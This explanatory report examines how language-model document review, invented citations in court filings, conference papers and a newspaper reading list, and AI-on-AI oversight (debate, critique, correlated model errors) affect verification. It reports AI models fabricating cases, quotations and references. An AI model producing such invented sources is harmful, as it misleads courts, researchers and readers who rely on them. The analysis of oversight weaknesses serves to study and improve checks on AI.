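The most discussed comparison so far came from the law firm Redgrave in June 2026. Keeling's *Results Are In* summarises it on the website of Relativity, which sells both tools. One lawyer wrote instructions for a language model, while 24 reviewers worked with older software that ranked the documents for them. Both reviews covered about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it bore on whether a company had obeyed federal rules, so recognising the topic was not enough.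 An expert had judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result, and found 73 relevant.

| | Language model | Ranking software and 24 reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the language model's selections counted as final, while the older software only chose which documents to show the reviewers, who could reject them. The reviewers saw 97% of the relevant documents, or about 71 of the 73, and approved about 47. If the same reviewers had been able to reject the language model's selections, its recall would have fallen from 88% to about 60%.

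The older software had done its part well, though its task was easy. It showed the reviewers 76% of the whole collection, and a random selection of that size would have included about 76% of the relevant documents. The documents were lost in the human review, as usually happens when two checkers must agree. It is less clear whether the reviewers were wrong. They rejected 34% of the documents that the expert thought relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that they thought relevant.

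Cormack and Grossman conclude that the language model was comparable to the older method, not better. They also report that their own program, trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, matched the language model and ran in seconds on ordinary hardware. As in 2011, they had a stake in the result because one of the methods they compared was their own. The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the margins of error are wide (78% to 94% for the language model's recall).

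The expert was fallible too. After the main comparison, he reread 151 documents that he had rejected and the language model had selected, with the model's reasons in front of him, and changed 10 to relevant. Keeling presents this as a benefit of using AI as a second reader, and points out that the expert usually stood by his original decision. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, objects that nobody tested whether the expert had corrected real mistakes or had merely been persuaded by the model's reasons. That would have required another expert to check the first, and a similar second look at the documents he had accepted. The objection seems fair, given how often people follow wrong advice from a machine.

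Other recent results are harder to judge. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested Relativity's language-model tool against human reviewers' decisions on 1,600 documents from a real case. They report 89% recall and 85% precision, but more mixed results when the tool sorted documents by legal issue. The software company Everlaw tested its own product. In *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data*, Pasternak writes that it beat first-level reviewers' recall by 36%, but a direct comparison was possible in only one of four sets of documents. A press release for another vendor, carried by ChannelBiz as *Syllo and Elite Litigation Practitioners Reveal How Agentic AI Document Review*, reports estimated recall of 99.4% in one case and 100% in several others.

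A recall score of 100% depends on who decided which documents were relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite a test in which a state archivist judged the same documents twice, and his two sets of decisions overlapped by between 60% and 81%. A tool that scored 100% against one set of a person's judgments could score noticeably lower against another set from the same person.

### Sampling the discarded documents

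If nobody can be trusted to know how complete a search is, its completeness should be measured every time, and courts and lawyers have moved some way towards this. An influential example is Gilbert (2018), a federal magistrate judge's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a dispute over chicken prices. Grossman wrote it as the court's special master, an outside expert who helps to manage a case. Under the order, the two sides negotiate any search terms, and a side that uses technology-assisted review must disclose its software and training method. When that side thinks it has finished, it must test the result on a random sample.

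Some lawyers also measure the software during the review with a *control set*, a random sample of documents that an expert judges at the start. Because the sample is never used for training, the team can use it to measure how well the software does on documents it was not trained on. Methods that learn from the reviewers' decisions throughout the review do not need a control set, but they still need a test at the end.

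The simplest final test, known as an elusion test, is to sample the documents that the software discarded and nobody read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers read 1 million of them and accepted 250,000. The software discarded the other 4 million. An expert then reads 2,000 of the discarded documents and finds 40 relevant ones, which is 2%. If the sample is typical, about 2% of the 4 million, or 80,000 documents, are relevant and missing. The estimated recall is then

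250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%

The sample might by chance contain too many or too few relevant documents. With 40 found, the true figure could reasonably be from about 57,000 to 109,000. Recall would then be between 70% and 81%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

But this calculation assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. To check that, the expert must also sample the documents that they accepted and rejected:

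| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers accepted | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Software discarded | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The estimated number of relevant documents is now 605,000, and the search found 225,000 of them. Recall is 37%, less than half of the first estimate. The sample of discarded documents was accurate, but it did not cover the pile that contained most of the missing documents.

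Reviewers who wrongly reject 40% of a pile would be unusually bad, but the problem is real. In the Redgrave study, the older software's own test found nothing relevant among the discarded documents and reported 100% recall, while the expert's sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. ACEDS also describes a 2024 comparison by Grossman and four colleagues, in which testing only the discarded documents sometimes overestimated recall by between 16 and 36 percentage points. In the worst of these cases it gave 91% instead of 55%. (The article's author, Douglas Forrest, works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who generally want stricter tests of what the other side hands over.)

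Lawyers had started to measure the accuracy of their software, but they still trusted human reviewers without measuring theirs. The order in the chicken case avoids this by requiring a mixed sample of 3,000 documents drawn from all three piles. An expert judges each document without knowing which pile it came from or what anyone had decided about it. The order also applies to reviews that use no software. According to ACEDS, courts in two later cases, about Uber and the price of insulin, rejected proposals to sample only the discarded documents and required the fuller test.

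The order treats an estimated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but does not make it a pass mark. The other side also receives every relevant, unprivileged document in the sample that the search missed. The misses may not matter if these documents only repeat what the search found, but a single new and important one could justify further searching. The other side has a strong motive to find fault, unlike the reviewers in most of the other checks in this report.

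Even this test is accurate only if the side doing the search has already gathered the right files. Lawyers often narrow a collection with keywords before anyone reviews it, and documents lost at that point are in none of the three piles. If the keywords keep 50% of the relevant documents and the review finds 70% of those, the whole process finds 35%, though the test would show 70%.

### What a signature can rest on

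Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to make a "reasonable inquiry" before signing, but the inquiry does not have to be perfect, and the rule has to be read alongside others that limit the cost of discovery. Lawyers who had paid people to read every document could feel they had met this standard. Roitblat and colleagues argue that if human review is reasonable, using a computer that does equally well must be reasonable too. This is a sensible way to compare the two methods, but it accepts human review because it was customary, and their own results give reason to doubt how reliable that review was.

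Whether people or software review the documents, the lawyer who signs has rarely read them. In the Verizon review, each reviewer saw an average of about 7,100 of the 1.6 million items. A properly drawn sample gives the lawyer better evidence of completeness than knowing that somebody looked at every page.

A lawyer's duties before relying on a language model are less settled. *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, reports that no court had yet declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant. The few rulings that came close dealt with other matters, such as invented citations in briefs. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) advises that the supervising lawyer needs a working understanding of how the tool functions and where it fails. Cameron adds that a lawyer cannot satisfy the duty with a number a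 tool reports about its own work.

### What reading did besides sorting

All of these studies score a yes-or-no decision about relevance. Reviewers may do other useful things while they read, and lawyers who defend human review often have these in mind.

One of these is recognising privileged documents. The Verizon review had a separate team for it, but Roitblat and colleagues did not use that team's decisions, and Cameron notes that the Redgrave study did not test entries in a privilege log, the list of documents that a side is withholding. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence on whether software protects a client's secrets better or worse than people do. Grossman and Cormack cite a case in which a court treated privilege as lost partly because a side had produced over 30% too many documents. The language model's precision was 29%, meaning that about seven in ten of the documents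 it selected were irrelevant, so handing them over without a separate privilege review would be a considerable risk. Under the chicken order, the expert marks privileged documents in the sample, but 3,000 documents are too few to find a handful of sensitive letters among millions.

Document review is also supposed to train junior lawyers by showing them how people in a business write to each other and how scattered papers become evidence. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested whether doing a lot of review makes lawyers better at anything afterwards. Much of this training had probably disappeared before language models arrived. In the 1990s, the law firm's own junior attorneys sorted the paper, whereas the reviewers in the Redgrave study were contract lawyers. Firms hire contract lawyers for a single project and keep little of the skill they gain, because they leave when it ends.

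The chicken order still requires a lawyer who knows the case and the requests to judge the samples, and every estimate of recall depends on that person's judgment. If experts acquire this judgment by reading many documents, firms that stop having people do that reading could eventually weaken the test as well as the review. Gan and Gan's model predicts that an employer with a good automated checker will let such skill decline. Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field* reports Keeling's own view that generative AI was not yet an adequate full substitute for human review, so firms will presumably need some of these experts for a while.

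Noticing something nobody asked about, such as an altered date, is the purest example of an incidental check and the hardest to assess. Blair and Maron's week of searching is the best evidence here that reading can lead to facts no search would have found, because each new name for the equipment came from a document they had just read. But they were two specialists with time to follow leads. A contract reviewer with a quota and 7,100 documents to review may not know enough to see that something is odd, or may have nobody to tell. Roitblat and colleagues doubted that many of the 225 lawyers knew much about the business issues or the case strategy when they started. They argue that discovery can never be fully automatic because the lawyers running the case have to understand the evidence. That is a reason for those lawyers to read the important documents, but it doesn't justify having 225 others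 read everything.

Software could take over some of this noticing if asked. ACEDS suggests using AI to look for gaps in the dates of a production, reports that people mention but nobody has handed over, and people who took part in important conversations but whose files nobody searched. These are good suggestions, but the article gives no measurements of how well they work, and they cover only the oddities that someone has thought to list.

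No one has measured how often reviewers who are sorting documents for relevance also report problems they weren't asked to find. Researchers could do this without waiting for a lawsuit by altering dates, removing pages and adding a few suspicious letters in a public collection such as the Enron emails. They would then ask human reviewers and language models to sort the collection for relevance, and record which of these problems each reported unprompted.

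## Invented sources in court filings, papers and newspapers

Some legal briefs now cite decisions that no court ever made, and researchers and journalists have published references to papers and books that nobody wrote. These *invented citations* usually come from language models.

### What it took to cite something

To cite a decision, a lawyer used to take its name, volume and page number from the decision itself or from another text that cited it, so someone had normally handled the real source. Nobody planned this work as an error check, but it helped keep invented citations rare. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points to an American example from 2009 but describes such cases as isolated before language models.

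Citing a source never proved that the author had read it. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier estimate that researchers copy a substantial fraction of their references from other papers without looking at the original. In the paper's own survey, 41.5% of the 94 valid respondents admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them. Copying spreads mistakes such as wrong page numbers, but a copied reference usually leads back to a real source.

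Readers used to have some reason to trust a reference that looked complete, because somebody had probably taken the details from a real source. A language model that writes references without searching removes that reason. As Xu and colleagues explain, it combines the names of real authors with a plausible title and a well-known journal. References follow strict formats, which models imitate very well. Many readers still trust references that look complete, although the details may now take no work to produce.

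Better models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been ChatGPT's free default at some point up to late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. A citation failed if the case did not exist or if the reference belonged to a case with another name. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models failed, compared with 1.23% from the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and 6.57% from GPT-5.1. If a brief has 20 citations and each fails independently, the chance of at least one bad citation is 22% at the 1.23% rate and 74% at the 6.57% rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones, which take longer to verify. Models released since late 2025 may do better.

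### The register of court cases

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin, is the best-known register of these errors in court. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An early entry is Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 New York case in which a brief cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the opponent and the court questioned the lawyers, they supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

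On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. The number attributed to lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by early October.

The total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 in mid-May 2026, an increase of about five cases a day. The problem may have stopped accelerating, or one person may be unable to record cases much faster than that. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government in December that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".

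The register includes an invented citation only if its author missed it, someone caught it and a court wrote about it. The 2,184 entries include warnings as well as penalties, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. Other registers give different totals. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797 decisions.

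None of these registers has a useful denominator. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* makes a rare attempt at one and finds one documented error for every 41,000 US cases filed since January 2023. As the article acknowledges, this leaves out errors that nobody caught, and most of the filings in those cases may have involved no AI. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often an AI-assisted brief contains an invented case.

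The same gap makes it hard to say which lawyers are most at risk. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to read the draft, which might explain the pattern. But most law firms are small, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file.

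### A brief with five signatures

Having several lawyers sign a brief does little to catch invented material if none of them looks up the cases. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent dispute, the US District Court for the District of Kansas asked five lawyers to explain how two briefs they had all signed came to contain invented material.

| Lawyer | Work on the briefs before filing |
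| --- | --- |
| Author of the faulty passages | Used ChatGPT to find cases and did not check them |
| Lead lawyer | Did not look at either brief |
| Senior colleague | Did not read either brief and was abroad when they were filed |
| Junior colleague | Wrote other sections, added exhibit numbers and suggested typing corrections |
| Local counsel | Read both briefs in full but looked up none of the citations |

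Lawyers from other states need local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the court, to file documents there. The local counsel in this case received the drafts on the day they were due. He told the court that none of the quotations or citations had drawn his attention, so he relied on the people who had written them. In an earlier draft in the same case, he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the original decision and corrected the citation. He missed the citations from ChatGPT because they didn't look wrong.

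The author had asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order deciding the dispute in his client's favour, with supporting cases. The court listed eleven problems in the main brief, only one of which was a nonexistent case. Most of the others were real cases with invented quotations, or real cases that did not support the argument. One of the real cases had been decided the other way on the point at issue. Checking only that each case existed would have missed nearly all of these problems.

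The judge held that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The judge fined the author $5,000 and the two lawyers who had read nothing $3,000 each. The judge imposed no further sanction on the junior lawyer, who had not been asked by superiors to check the law and would have had to second-guess someone with 30 years' experience.

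Courts differ on how much receiving a draft late excuses local counsel. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge fined two lawyers but not the local counsel, who took responsibility but said he had received the filing at the last minute. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports another case, in which the court ordered local counsel to pay more than $14,000 of the other side's costs for failing to "meaningfully participate".

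### Who finds the invented cases

Overstock's lawyers found the errors in the Kansas briefs. Opponents often find such errors, according to Bloomberg Government, and judges sometimes do, but nobody seems to have counted how often each group does. An opponent reads a brief to answer it, so finding an invented case is incidental. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the defendants exposed invented citations only five days after the plaintiffs filed them.

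However, opponents do not report every error. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. Ibspot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a Pennsylvania trademark case, lawyers working for the judge found eight defective citations. The judge began drafting an order about them, then waited to see whether the opponent's reply would also contain false citations. The reply contained none, but the opponent flagged only one invented quotation.

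That opponent may have noticed more than it reported. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, explains that many citations support side points not worth disputing. Software can check citations in bulk, but a lawyer still has to confirm each suspected error and write it up, and the client pays for that time.

The senior lawyer at the firm that wrote the Pennsylvania brief said she had asked the law clerk who helped prepare it to confirm every citation. But the clerk had used AI tools for the research, and the spreadsheet the clerk later supplied to explain the cases also appeared to come from AI. A check by the same person using the same tools was likely to miss the same errors.

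In a California dispute over custody of a dog, two invented cases got past several people and into a court order. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that one side's lawyer cited them in a letter. The other side's lawyer replied without noticing they were invented, then drafted a proposed order that cited them as real, and the trial court adopted it. The second lawyer's client lost and appealed because of the invented cases, but the appeals court ruled that the client had given up the objection, since the client's own lawyer had put them in the order.

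Some courts now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. A California appeals court refused to award one side its legal fees partly because that side had not reported its opponent's invented citations. ABA Journal reports that a Minnesota court said it "should not be left as the last line of defense". Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a slippery slope.

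Making lawyers responsible for checking their opponents' citations would make an incidental check deliberate, but clients would then pay for work the other side's lawyers had skipped. Courts can reduce that unfairness by ordering the lawyers at fault to repay the cost. In an Illinois case, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their invented citations, according to Bloomberg Government. Such orders give lawyers a financial reason to check both their own citations and their opponents'.

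Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to find errors in a filing, but they can make the same errors themselves. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court* describes a Mississippi case in which both sides' filings contained invented citations. Out-of-state lawyers had supplied both filings, and local counsel on each side had signed them. The court found the errors when it reviewed the filings.

### Research papers

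Readers of a scientific paper have less reason to look up its references than a legal opponent has to look up the citations in a court filing. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. At two minutes each, looking up 40 references would take a reviewer 80 minutes. Reviewers in the BMJ's planted-error experiment spent just under two hours on the whole paper.

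*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used software to check accepted papers from four computing conferences for invented references. In 2025, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at USENIX Security contained at least two references that were probably invented. Some award-winning papers had them too.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software compared titles with several databases and flagged 2,950 papers, and people then looked for the suspicious references by hand. They confirmed the problem in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). About two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references, which a reviewer would have had to spot among some 40 others.

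Unlike the court registers, these studies can give a rate, because the researchers examined every paper in a collection, whether or not anyone had complained. Their results still differ, even for the same conference. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the company GPTZero found invented citations in at least 53 of the NeurIPS papers from 2025, about 1%.

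| Study | Papers from 2025 | What counts as a bad reference | Papers affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero, reported by Goldman | NeurIPS | Invented or altered reference, confirmed by a person | 1.1%, at least one each |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | The work does not exist or its list of authors is substantially wrong | About 5%, at least two each |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences | No matching work, or at least two details wrong, confirmed by a person | 2.6%, at least one each |
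| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences | No work with that title, confirmed by a person | 1.6%, at least one each |

The definition matters because models often alter a real reference instead of inventing one. If a model adds three imaginary co-authors to a real paper, Russinovich and colleagues may count the reference as bad, while Xu and colleagues will accept it because the title exists. Neither group counts ordinary slips such as a wrong year.

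Human confirmation also lowers the count. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, started with 464 suspect references and could verify only 30 as invented. GPTZero had a person confirm every citation its software flagged, whereas Russinovich and colleagues describe the ones they found as likely inventions. This difference may explain much of the gap between their NeurIPS figures, although Russinovich and colleagues counted only papers with two or more bad references, which should have made their figure lower.

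Researchers can also check different parts of the reference list. Sakai and colleagues examined only references that mentioned their own field's conferences or arXiv, a large preprint archive. They trusted the authors in doubtful cases and presented their total as a minimum.

The rate also depends on whether references or papers are counted. Suppose 1,000 papers have 40 references each, and 100 of the 40,000 references are invented. That is 0.25% of references, but 10% of papers if each affected paper has one invented reference, or 1% if each has ten. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyses 100 of the NeurIPS citations, found that 92% of the affected papers had one or two and the rest had 4 to 13.

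Some untraceable references have causes other than language models. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT existed. The rise to 1.61% in 2025 is more informative than either figure alone. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes two larger studies. One found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers, and the other estimated about 147,000 across four large collections in 2025. Both found an increase after language models became common, but neither proves where any single citation came from. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, could have produced some of them.

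The NeurIPS board told Goldman that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper. An author might, for example, give a model a partial description of a real paper and ask it to format the reference. The board seems right about many papers, so an invented reference is less serious in them than in a legal brief, where the cited case may be the whole basis of the argument. The board's reasoning does not apply when no real source supports the claim. Retraction Watch reports that a librarian, acting on a hunch, searched for all 14 references in a Springer Nature journal article on recovery from bowel surgery and found that 12 did not exist.

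### Newspapers and technical articles

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. The list credited real authors with invented books, including Isabel Allende with a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*. A freelance writer had compiled it with AI and had not checked the result. King Features, which sells ready-made material to newspapers, included the list in a summer supplement. The Sun-Times inserted the supplement without having its own editors review it, assuming King Features had done so. The Philadelphia Inquirer published it too, and readers then noticed that they could not find the books.

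If anyone working on the supplement had needed a cover picture or a price for each book, they would probably have discovered the problem by accident. More copy editors would have helped only if somebody had sent them the supplement.

Editors who do read the text face a different problem. In *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship*, Rachel Andrew (2026) describes managing writers who turn engineers' drafts into published guides for Google's Chrome browser. An expert's draft might need a lot of rewriting, but the editors could generally assume its technical content was right. They asked questions to make it clearer and worked through each tutorial as its first user.

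Drafts now arrive polished but wrong. An expert may have asked an AI tool to improve the wording and not noticed that it also changed the code or the meaning. Other contributors have to cover subjects they know less well and rely on AI for the research. Editors therefore have to check whether software has the functions a draft describes, or whether a person said the words in a quotation. Andrew points out that this takes enough editors with technical knowledge. This is one manager's experience, and Andrew was not aware of any such error getting through at Chrome. But it suggests that experienced editors can no longer rely on clumsy writing and obvious plagiarism to help them recognise a contributor who does not know the subject.

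### New checks in courts and at conferences

Several courts have responded by requiring more assurances from lawyers about their filings. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filings to include verification that the legal authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library. A Delaware order in *Dorsey v. Jones* (Wright, 2025) requires a statement that names the AI tool, identifies the passages it wrote and confirms that a person has reviewed them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule but decided against it, Vaquill reports.

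These promises largely repeat an existing duty. All five lawyers in the Kansas case had already certified, by signing the filing, that they had made a reasonable inquiry. A more specific statement may remind an author to check, but it doesn't give local counsel more time to do so on the day of the deadline.

The local counsel in the Pennsylvania case made a more practical change. The New York firm agreed to send him every filing at least 48 hours before it is due, with all the cited decisions attached. This gives him time to return a draft and lets him see the sources as well as the citations. He should still obtain some of the decisions himself, since the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca also produced copies of the decisions they cited, and those copies were fake.

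The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) added a check that does not depend on the authors. For its 2026 meeting, software extracted the references from submissions and searched for them in several databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, such as when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The area chairs, who help to decide on papers, therefore examined the flagged references, and the programme chairs then rechecked them all. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal.

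ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions without full review for breaking its rules. In its account, ICLR does not say how many of those had invented references or estimate how many invented references the software missed.

The human part of such a check costs far more than the software. Russinovich and colleagues report that their automated audit cost about four cents a paper in one scan, while Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to examine 2,530 flagged citations. Sakai and colleagues found an invented reference in only one in ten of the papers that the software flagged, but in about three in four of those with four or more flags. A conference short of people could start with those, but if it stopped there it would miss most of the affected papers.

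More accurate software would save some of this labour. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged nearly half of all genuine citations, while a specialised tool called CiteAudit was right 97.2% of the time. If CiteAudit is equally accurate on genuine references, it would still wrongly flag about one reference in a paper with 40 genuine ones.

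Legal citations are harder to check because many of the errors involve real cases. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5 access to a legal database. The model found 82.8% of the errors and reliably caught citations to cases that did not exist. But it found only 18.2% of wrong page references, and its overall score implies that about half of the problems it flagged were not errors. Some failures occurred because the decisions or their page numbers were not freely available.

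STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, requires authors who submit papers to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which one of them explains the work. The video takes some effort to make and is evidence of whether an author understands the paper, but it does not test the references. It is weaker evidence than answering questions would be, because an author could read out a script that a model wrote.

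In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis proposes dropping the requirement for extensive references, which he considers increasingly perfunctory. Einstein's first paper on special relativity had none. Dropping the requirement would remove many invented references, along with many real ones that nobody reads. It would also make it harder for readers to find the basis for a claim, which matters more when the author may not have checked it.

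Another option is to stop the model from writing references at all. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a design in which the software first retrieves real documents and gives each an identification number. The model may cite only by number. Ordinary software then confirms that the number belongs to a retrieved document and fills in the author, title and date from the database. This restores the old guarantee that a citation leads to something real. It does not ensure that the document supports the claim, so it would have prevented little of the trouble in the Kansas brief, where nearly all the cases were real.

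## What AI oversight proposals would have to rebuild

Lawyers and researchers once had the source in front of them when they cited it, which served as a check even though they didn't think of it as one. Software that lets a model cite only documents it has retrieved is a deliberate replacement for that check. The steps that caught errors had other useful properties too, and anyone designing AI oversight has to supply these properties deliberately or manage without them.

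| Property | Evidence that it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Misses that differ from the producer's | Human reviewers raised about nine concerns per scientific paper that no AI reviewer did |
| Contact with the source | Transcriptionists who had the doctor's recording removed 94% of the software's errors |
| Knowledge of context | Hospital secretaries with no medical training copied every drug order and intercepted almost no errors |
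| Power to stop the work | Australian lawyers saw that income averaging was unlawful but could not end it |
| Personal answerability | After a court case over invented citations, a local counsel got the right to see every filing 48 hours early |
| Feedback to the producer | Sydney hospitals added a warning to their ordering software after staff reported the errors it allowed |
| Practice that renews skill | Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI after their clinics began using it |
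| Capacity that keeps pace with output | When a software company's output tripled, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% |

The evidence for these eight properties is uneven. Norwegian doctors showed no lasting decline after using AI. Referees who had to sign their reports found no more errors than anonymous ones, so answerability probably helps only people who also have the time and means to check. Not every check needs all eight, since a program that adds up a column needs no knowledge of context. But one missing property can make the others useless, as it did for the Australian lawyers.

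Whether a check works today depends largely on reviewers' contact with the source, knowledge of context and power to stop the work. A short trial of an oversight method cannot test practice, feedback and capacity, which determine whether the check will still work in five years.

### AI models that argue with each other

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, usually a person, who decides which made the better case. Each model is more likely to win if it exposes the other's mistakes. Suppose one model argues that a 300-page contract lets a company cancel without notice, and its opponent points to a clause on page 212 that forbids this. The judge only has to read that clause. This partly answers Bainbridge's objection that a supervisor cannot tell a plausible wrong answer from a right one, because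 the opposing model finds the weak point and the supervisor only has to recognise it.

AI critique is a simpler version, in which one model lists the faults in another's work and a person decides which of them are real. Both methods give feedback to the producer and can be scaled up as output grows, although the judge's time is still limited.

Neither method guarantees that anyone reads the source. If both debaters rely on the same faulty summary of the contract, the judge may never hear about page 212. An opponent can also expose only the errors they notice, and opposing lawyers did not always notice each other's invented citations.

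Many companies have a second model review the first one's work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as "AI evaluating AI, with no external ground truth". They propose recording the reasoning a model relies on in a form people can inspect, along with who has validated it. That would add some accountability and let later users build on earlier checks. But a person still has to validate the reasoning, so the proposal saves time only if people often reuse the same pieces of it.

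### How often different models make the same mistakes

AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so a second model may have learned the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

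Comparing models' shared errors with people's is more informative than comparing them with random choice, because a tempting wrong option attracts people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

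Voting among models does not remove errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

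The panel of nine models that was worth about two independent votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The estimate uses a standard formula for k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine AI judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong.

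Some of those errors are debatable. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and they were often divided. But the models were worth only 2.7 votes even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed. By a rougher estimate, ten people were worth between four and six votes, so people also make many of the same mistakes as each other, though fewer than the models do.

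Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). Calculations from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. A few of the 17 may be mistakes in the answer key, which would look the same in the data. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed when every answer is wrong, but a reviewer that runs a calculation or looks up a document can still find an error that every model made.

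### What shared errors do to AI review

The miss rates in the survival formula can be multiplied only when misses are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their misses:

share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The measured correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. A simple classifier extracted each model's judgment from its internal activity. The table applies these and some other values to invented miss rates.

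| Each model's miss rate | Correlation | Errors both miss | Share of the first model's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0 | 9.0% | 70% |
| 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% | 52% |
| 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% | 45% |
| 25% | 0.36 | 13.0% | 48% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 3.1% | 38% |

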